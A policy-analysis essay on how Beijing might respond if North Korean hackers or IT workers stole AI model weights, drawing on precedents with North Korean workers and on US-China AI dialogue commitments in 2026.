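Beijing would probably act quickly against North Koreans who stole weights from a Chinese AI laboratory. If they stole from an American one, Beijing would more likely ask Washington for better evidence, say little in public and perhaps send the thieves home. Nobody has publicly documented either kind of theft, so these forecasts depend on how China has treated North Korean workers, bankers and suspected spies, and on how closely stealing a model resembles what those people did.

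### From workers to weights

China can act against North Koreans on its territory, and foreign governments have told it where some of them are. It often left them alone anyway, but it reportedly made an arrest when the stolen secrets were Chinese.

China's ability to act against people on its territory carries over well to AI theft. The Dandong police reportedly expelled more than a hundred factory workers at short notice and could also detain a team of 15 programmers, who would need somewhere to live whatever they stole. Stolen files are harder to police because the authorities have to know which server holds them.

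China has also had plenty of information about the workers. A year before the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team published its October 2025 report, members of the team gave China most of the report's China-related material, including the names of North Koreans and of Chinese citizens who helped them. A warning about stolen weights would be harder to produce, because the company would have to notice the theft and investigators would have to trace it to a particular place in China. Investigators have not publicly traced any recent theft by a hacking unit that precisely.

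Washington would then have to decide whether to share what it knew with Beijing, because reporting a server that holds a stolen model would also tell Chinese agencies where they can get a copy. Reporting a banker in Shenyang doesn't carry that risk, and Washington loses little if Beijing ignores the report.

China's inaction against North Korean hackers and IT workers is only a partial guide to how it would treat the theft of AI weights, because only some of its likely motives would still apply. Friendship with Pyongyang and indifference to American complaints would matter just as much. Demand for cheap North Korean labour, such as in Liaoning's seafood plants, would not. Local officials would therefore have less reason to protect the thieves, and the decision would more likely go up to Beijing. But the central government might want the model for itself, which would give it a new reason not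 to act.

The evidence that China acts when its own secrets are at stake is thin. It consists mainly of unnamed sources' reports of the April 2025 arrest in Shenyang, which concerned military technology. China does not always act when the victim is Chinese, either. The North Koreans who got jobs at a Chinese hospital network by fraud do not seem to have faced charges.

### Hours and months

Even a willing government could easily respond too late. The table compares how long it takes to copy a one-terabyte model with how long governments have taken to deal with North Korean workers.

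| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Copying the model at 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| Copying it at 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
| Argentina's first known steps after the MSMT's October 2025 report | About 3 months or less |
| Laos's reply about 19 named people | About 9 months |
| The time Resolution 2397 allowed for sending workers home | Up to 24 months |
| China's response to the 2024 notices about four IT teams | None known after about a year |

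In nine months, a thief could copy the model nearly 300 times at 100 megabits a second. If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second, a single copy would take about three months, roughly as long as Argentina needed to take its first steps.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to China, because a few police officers can seize a laptop, while sending home hundreds of workers takes buses, travel documents and North Korea's cooperation. But the delay seems to have come more from deciding to act than from acting, so a government trying to stop a theft in progress would need to have settled in advance who could order a server taken offline.

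Police who arrived a month after the theft might still find the computers running the model, stop a sale or arrest the team before it tried again, but they could not be sure of recovering every copy.

### Four possible cases

| Case | Beijing's interest | Nearest precedent | Likely response | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team in Shenyang steals an American laboratory's weights | Mixed: avoid a quarrel with Washington, stay friendly with Pyongyang, perhaps obtain the model | Yu Pu Ung, the banker who kept working after a government reported him | Requests for more evidence, then possibly a quiet return to North Korea | Moderate |
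| A team in China steals a Chinese laboratory's unreleased weights | Strong: protect a Chinese secret | The Shenyang arrest | Arrests and closer surveillance of other IT workers, with little publicity | Moderate |
| Stolen American weights sit on a server in China | Mixed, with a chance to copy the model unnoticed | No close one | The server may go offline, but without proof that nobody copied the files | Low |
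| Someone uses a stolen model against Chinese networks | Very strong: stop the attack | The Shenyang arrest and the tighter surveillance that followed | Quick defence, then private pressure on Pyongyang if North Koreans are responsible | High for the defence, low for the pressure |

The weights of the strongest American models would tempt Chinese agencies because China cannot get these models legitimately. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it publicly. Anthropic instead gave access to a group of organisations that wanted to protect their systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the group included no Chinese institutions and that Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for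 access. As of July, the US government still restricted a later version, Mythos 5, to approved American users.

Beijing would also have a reason to stop the thieves, since it has no obvious interest in letting North Korea, a neighbour whose hackers already steal from China, have a model that is good at breaking into computers. If Chinese officials thought this danger outweighed the benefit of getting a copy themselves, they might act faster than they did against Yu. They could also take a copy first and then arrest the team.

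China's duty under the UN resolutions to send North Korean workers home is a poor remedy here. If the police only sent the team back, they would deliver the thieves, and possibly their hard drives, to Pyongyang. Washington would want the police to seize the computers and question the men first. It could not expect to try the men in the United States, because it has no extradition treaty with China.

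Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their models, so a thief who stole one before its release would usually gain only a few weeks or months. That may be changing, as Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had been discussing limits on overseas access to the country's most capable models. If Beijing adopted such limits, North Korean theft of those models' weights would bypass them, and the police would have a clear reason to treat the theft as a security matter.

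North Korea might still take the risk. The MSMT describes it as "highly risk-acceptant" in its hacking, and its workers already seem to have endangered their position in China once, over military technology. Beijing may not treat a private company's model as seriously as a drone design. A laboratory that works with the armed forces would probably get more help from the police than a start-up that makes chatbots.

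The thieves could be in Pyongyang, with only the stolen weights on a server in China. American investigators could help the Chinese police find the files by sending a digital fingerprint, a short code that anyone can compute from a file but cannot turn back into it. The police could then search a server for a match without receiving the weights from Washington. The search would fail if the thieves had encrypted the files or altered them even slightly, because either would change the fingerprint.

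Suppose the police found a match and told Washington that they had deleted the files. Washington could check that the server no longer responded, but not whether anyone had copied them first. No Chinese agency is publicly known to have taken data from North Korean hackers, but a frontier model is more tempting than most of what the hackers steal. American officials might therefore ask the hosting company to disconnect the server without explaining why, or say nothing and look for another way to disable it.

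Chinese authorities would defend a Chinese bank or power company against any attacker. If North Korean hackers attacked one with a stolen AI model, though, the authorities might not know that the attackers were North Korean or that the model was stolen. If they recognised an American model, they might suspect the United States first. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that governments which deeply distrust each other could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation.

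Washington would therefore have its own reason to tell Beijing about a theft early, even at the risk of exposing the weights. If it waited until somebody had used the model to attack a Chinese bank, its claim that the model had been stolen would sound like an excuse.

China could pressure Pyongyang by sending IT workers home or restricting North Korea's internet connection through China. But North Korea also has a connection through Russia, and such pressure would come after the theft.

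### Is a stolen model too serious to compare with a work permit?

Beijing might overlook programmers who build gambling websites but act at once against people with a dangerous AI model, because the model would pose a more serious threat.

Part of the workers' pay goes to weapons programmes, so they are not as harmless as street traders. But one programmer's wages make little difference to a missile programme, whereas a stolen model could help hackers break into Chinese companies within weeks. This is a good reason to be less confident that China would do nothing about a stolen model, especially if its officials had seen what the model could do.

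Beijing does not want nuclear weapons to spread, and it might also treat powerful AI this way. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the US president, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

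Both understandings concern what the two governments do with their own weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side's restraint in 2024 depended on the other's, and neither promised to police a third country. China's treatment of North Korea's nuclear programme is a closer comparison. China was firmer in 2017 and early 2018, when its relations with Pyongyang were poor, than it has been since. If Beijing handled AI theft the same way, its response would depend on its relations with Kim Jong Un at the time.

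The most awkward objection is that Chinese companies that want to know how American models work could use the stolen weights themselves. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used distillation to copy some of the abilities of OpenAI's models. Asia Times (2026) reported that protecting intellectual property was expected to be near the top of the agenda when Trump received Xi in September 2026. If Washington thinks Chinese companies copy American models, it will hesitate to tell Beijing where a stolen one is. Beijing may also take a request for help as another accusation.

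The accusations do not show how Beijing would treat a theft by North Koreans. Distillation uses only the answers that a developer's own service provides, so evidence of it does not show that a company would accept stolen files or that its government would hand them over. A government can also want its companies to catch up with American ones without wanting the RGB to have the same model. But the accusations do justify a more pessimistic forecast for American weights than the workers' case alone, because Chinese companies might want the weights, while nobody in Beijing had a use for a North Korean banker's account numbers.

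Distrust goes well beyond distillation. Semafor found that even Americans who favoured an AI channel with China were wary of trusting it. After his trip to Shenzhen, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous", said people were using them in cyberattacks and said America's technological lead was the best defence. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the chip rules to test the two countries' improved relations.

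### What has Beijing promised?

Chinese leaders have called for preventing the misuse of AI, but they have not publicly said whom they want to keep it from. At the White House in September 2026, Xi told Trump that their countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to the Chinese account quoted in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. The phrase could cover misuse by North Korean hackers, fraudsters, terrorists or the American armed forces.

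In Shenzhen two months later, Xi called for more coordination against AI's "safety risks" and said AI should always remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). This is even further from theft, since a stolen model can still be under human control.

American officials have been more specific, and their wording seems to leave out North Korea. During the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep "nonstate actors" from obtaining the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) also describes the targets as non-state bad actors. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue, but the phrase "nonstate actors" was Bessent's.

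Taken literally, wording limited to non-state actors would cover a criminal who bought stolen weights from North Korea but not the hackers from North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau who stole them. North Korean IT workers are harder to classify because they look like private freelancers but work for a state body. Beijing could use the distinction to keep North Korea out of the discussion, or Washington could argue that a front company counts as a non-state actor.

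Chinese experts have a similar focus. The Tsinghua centre worries that AI could give small groups or individuals abilities that once required an advanced state laboratory, at least in biology. It says neither China nor the United States would benefit. The same reasoning applies to North Korea, a poor state that could gain abilities far beyond those of its own laboratories. But the Chinese government would have to decide whether to apply that reasoning to an ally, and it does not appear to have made that decision publicly.

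### Where the talks with Washington stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not published any agreement about stolen models.

The previous official AI dialogue between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards trade and politics. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady relations with Washington, whereas the Americans wanted to manage particular risks. More than two years passed without another round. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls this gap remarkable given how fast AI was advancing.

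Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again, and in September they set up a formal dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from the two governments' statements are nearly identical, and neither defines an incident. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes the channel as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. The theft of a frontier model would probably qualify.

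Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the dialogue there would cover both the alert channel and methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The summit took place on 19 November. Both governments had also promised a separate round of technical talks, but there appears to be no public report that one took place that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

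The channel may therefore exist mainly on paper. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will get "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies have the authority to follow up. The 2024 notices about IT teams, for example, may never have reached the police in Shenyang.

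Experts disagree about how much to ask for. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the two governments could define red lines on several dangers, including model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think that is too ambitious and would start with regular exchanges of information between technical experts. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also stress getting into the habit of talking before an emergency.

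Theft may be easier to agree on than most of Triolo's list, because policing it doesn't require either government to limit its own AI. Breaking into a company's computers is already a crime in both countries. Trump has resisted new rules for AI, but before the September summit he wrote that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. A request to arrest thieves fits that view. In Shenzhen, Xi praised the two countries' cooperation on drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud, and said it could go further. It would be more natural to handle a theft case through police who already work together on fraud than through diplomats who discuss the future of AI.

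### What could an agreement ask for?

A promise to prevent misuse would be almost impossible to check. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that their governments should give timely responses to each other's requests about malicious cyber activity, but they set no deadline. A new agreement could specify a number of days.

| Request | A specific commitment | How the other side could check it |
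|---|---|---|
| A named contact | An office that can give orders to the police and answers at any hour | Unannounced test calls |
| A deadline for replies | Acknowledgement within an hour, a decision on disconnecting a server within six, a written account within 30 days | The times of the messages |
| Preserved evidence | Connection logs, customer details and payment records, kept for at least a year | Comparison with the victim's own logs |
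| Action on known teams | A list of when each named person entered and left, and which accounts the banks froze | Comparison with login, payment and travel records |

The deadlines would have to match the speed of copying. If a company noticed a theft at once and the files were passing through a Chinese server at 100 megabits a second, a decision within six hours would stop the transfer with about a quarter of the model copied, and an incomplete set of weights would be of little use. But a company might notice much later, when the deadline would matter more for catching the thieves than for saving the model.

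A hard drive that the police keep as evidence may also hold the stolen weights. The agreement could call for them to keep the logs and customer records but erase the model files, ideally with an American official present. Someone may already have copied the weights by then. The logs would still be useful because the victim's records should show the same amount of data leaving at the same time. Large differences would suggest that somebody had altered one set.

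Both governments could test the arrangement without waiting for a theft. The MSMT's report has annexes on Korea Mangyongdae, Shenyang Geumpungri and Kyonghung, and another on people who moved from Laos to China. Washington could ask Beijing to account for the people in them within 90 days, as Laos did for 19 people, and to freeze the bank accounts listed for Geumpungri. China would not have to accept the MSMT's authority, because it could check the entries against its own border and bank records. It might well object to discussing UN sanctions in talks about AI, in which case Washington could make the same request through the police.

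A failure would be more informative than a success. If the authorities could not report in three months on 14 people at Korea Mangyongdae whose passport details are public, there would be little reason to expect them to answer a request about a server in six hours. A successful report would show only that the channel works when Beijing has little to lose and nothing to gain by keeping what it finds. Beijing could even pass the test by sending home teams it already wanted to be rid of.

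Beijing would reasonably expect the same in return. If North Korean hackers hid a Chinese laboratory's unreleased weights on a rented server in Virginia, American intelligence agencies would have a chance to copy a rival's model. Washington would have to accept the same deadlines and inspections, including a Chinese official in the room when the files were erased.
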